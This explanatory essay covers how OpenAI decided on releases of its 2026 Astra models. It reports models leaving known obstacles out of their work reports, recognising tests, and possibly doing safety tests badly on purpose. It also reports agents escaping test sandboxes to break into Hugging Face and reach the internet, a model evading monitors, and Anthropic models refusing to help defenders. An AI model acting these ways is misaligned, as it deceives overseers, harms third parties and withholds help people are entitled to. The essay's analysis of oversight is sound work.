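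The decision applied to only one model in the series. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier update to establish stronger safeguards, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work and showed more signs of recognising tests. Incomplete reporting was one of OpenAI's two reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. The published comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.1 Astra, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI reduced the fault to an acceptable level or accepted more of it than before. The blogger thezvi,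 in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow with each model.

The September decision confirms that faults in a model's behaviour can stop a launch, as OpenAI promised after it overruled its testers in April 2025.

### Why a bad result counts for more than a good one

A claim that a model is safe covers everything people will ask it to do, so one confirmed serious failure is enough to refute it. Good results can't prove the claim, however many there are, because the tests may have missed the failures that matter. OpenAI could therefore justify withholding GPT-6.1 Astra on the basis of a few bad results, but testing could not have proved GPT-6 Astra safe.

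Findings about ability are especially one-sided. Breaking into a hardened browser once is enough to show that a model can do it, but a failure might mean only that the testers gave it the wrong tools or too little time.

A bad result can be wrong. OpenAI's monitor for agents has assigned its top severity level only by mistake or to examples made up to test it. In September OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had configured the tests wrongly. The UK institute might have gotten its result partly because the model had detected that its targets were imaginary.

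A calculation with invented figures shows how much false alarms matter. Suppose that one candidate model in ten has a serious fault. The table gives the chance that a model has such a fault after a bad or a clean result on each of three tests.

| Test | Faulty models it catches | Sound models it fails | Chance of a fault after a bad result | Chance of a fault after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
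| Sensitive | 80% | 5% | 64% | 2.3% |
| Easy to recognise | 40% | 5% | 47% | 6.6% |
| Prone to false alarms | 80% | 50% | 15% | 4.3% |

Whether the developer should go ahead depends on the cost of each mistake. If p is the chance of a fault, withholding the model is the better choice when

p × harm from releasing a faulty model > (1 − p) × cost of withholding a sound one

If the harm would be 19 times the cost, the developer should withhold the model whenever p is above 5 per cent. A bad result on any of the three tests then justifies withholding it. A clean result on the sensitive test justifies release, but a clean result on the test that models easily recognise does not. If the harm would be only three times the cost, the threshold rises to 25 per cent, and a bad result on the test prone to false alarms no longer justifies withholding the model.

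Good results are therefore evidence and can justify a release, even though they don't prove that the model has no faults. The more likely a test was to catch a fault, the stronger the evidence from passing it. Evaluation awareness greatly weakens the evidence because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

A developer also can't simply withhold every model that fails any test. If it runs 20 independent tests and each wrongly fails 5 per cent of sound models, 64 per cent of sound models will fail at least one. After a failure, someone has to read what the model did, look for errors in the set-up and try a different test. In the earlier example, failing a second independent test of the sensitive kind would raise the chance that the model has a fault from 64 to 97 per cent. Repeating the same flawed test would add almost no evidence.

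Excessive caution also does harm. Forlini reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to fight off the July attack by OpenAI's agents, but the models refused, so it turned to an openly available Chinese model. If a developer withholds a sound model, or trains it to refuse too much, defenders may have to do without help while attackers find other tools.

### When the harm comes before the launch

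A model can do harm before the public can use it, and weighing the downsides of a release leaves that harm out. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI did not find out until a week later. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

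A launch review could not have prevented this, because the damage happened during a test. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have stopped the attack. A model may be more dangerous during a test with those safeguards lowered than after its release.

Approval at launch therefore comes too late for any system that can already use tools in training, testing or everyday work inside the company. OpenAI responded by adding earlier checks. Astra-based models must now pass alignment tests before employees can use them as coding agents, and a period of restricted use follows. Monitors track every task in which such a model uses tools and alert staff who can stop it. The company also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and did not restart one large run until 28 August.

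These controls did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, an agent in training that was meant to work offline found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run went on for about two and a half hours before it was stopped. OpenAI says the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra. After the escape, the company paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Bloomberg reports that it resumed training after cutting off their internet access.

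Detection was much faster than in July, but the response still took hours. Cutting off internet access does not depend on anyone's grades, so it would contain even a model that had fooled every tester, as long as the barrier holds. In September, however, a supposedly offline agent found a way through.

### Who sees the model and who can stop it

Developers can extend grading beyond a single decision at launch in several ways. These differ mainly in how early someone outside the company can see the model and what that person can do about a bad result.

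With staged access, the developer lets chosen users try functions that it withholds from everyone else. OpenAI is watching how Astra performs among its alpha testers and plans to extend the cybersecurity functions through a programme called Daybreak Blue once it is confident that the model has "the right calibration". OpenAI chooses the testers and decides when it is confident enough. The Preparedness Framework, which required extra protection for a model at the critical level, is also OpenAI's own policy.

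Outside testers are more independent but usually get access late. Apollo had three days with a near-final model, which can be enough to find a fault but leaves little time to correct it through training. Apollo also couldn't read Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of tests with that of an older model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI still decided whether to launch, and it went ahead while the UK institute was investigating what the institute's own result meant. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, investigated the Hugging Face break-in only after it happened.

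Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, could see problems earlier. Anthropic committed to accepting them when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators with access to training runs and internal use might have taken less than a week to notice July's break-in. But the pledges are voluntary. Even with full access, evaluators can only advise unless the company has agreed to let them halt a run or delay a launch. If it ignores their advice and they can't publish without permission, they have little influence.

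After Astra's launch, OpenAI continues to monitor the model with classifiers, programs that sort activity into categories. They check its reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and can automatically stop a task if they detect possible unauthorised behaviour. ChatGPT users may then review the action and let it continue, but a task running through another company's software stops without that option. OpenAI warns that the system will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

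This kind of monitoring has become harder just as OpenAI has come to use it more widely. Astra reveals less in its reasoning than Sol and can sometimes evade monitors when told to. OpenAI still expects monitors to catch many highly destructive actions from the actions alone. Deliberate poor work, such as doing a safety test badly, is the greater problem because it looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI regards the model's own alignment as the main protection and monitoring as a second layer.

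The developer also controls the monitoring and can change the product being monitored. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. These agents encounter situations that single-task tests don't cover, so a grade given at launch may no longer apply to what people are using.

### Releasing a model to learn about it

A limited release can provide evidence that no laboratory test can. Real users find uses that neither testers nor forecasts from old conversations cover, and the model can't detect a test because the use is real. If something goes wrong, fewer people are harmed and the developer can withdraw access. OpenAI says that using Astra internally shaped the safeguards it added for the public. With a model like Astra, early access also gives defenders a chance to repair their systems before attackers have similar tools.

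But OpenAI chose its alpha testers because it trusts them, so their good conduct is weak evidence of what criminals would do with the same functions. A small group can also miss rare failures. Even if 200 testers each gave a model 50 tasks a day for 30 days and nothing went wrong, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 100,000 tasks, by the 3/n rule.

Limiting the number of users also doesn't limit what an agent can do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no customers. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o's flattering update within days and stop most of the harm, but withdrawing a model after a break-in doesn't recover stolen data or repair the victim's systems. A limited release is a reasonable way to look for faults that are fairly common and easy to reverse, once other tests have shown that severe ones are unlikely.

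OpenAI may also be tempted to widen access too soon. Forlini reports that it regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so the company that judges the trial also profits from its success. Its judgement would be easier to trust if it announced beforehand which results would make it stop.
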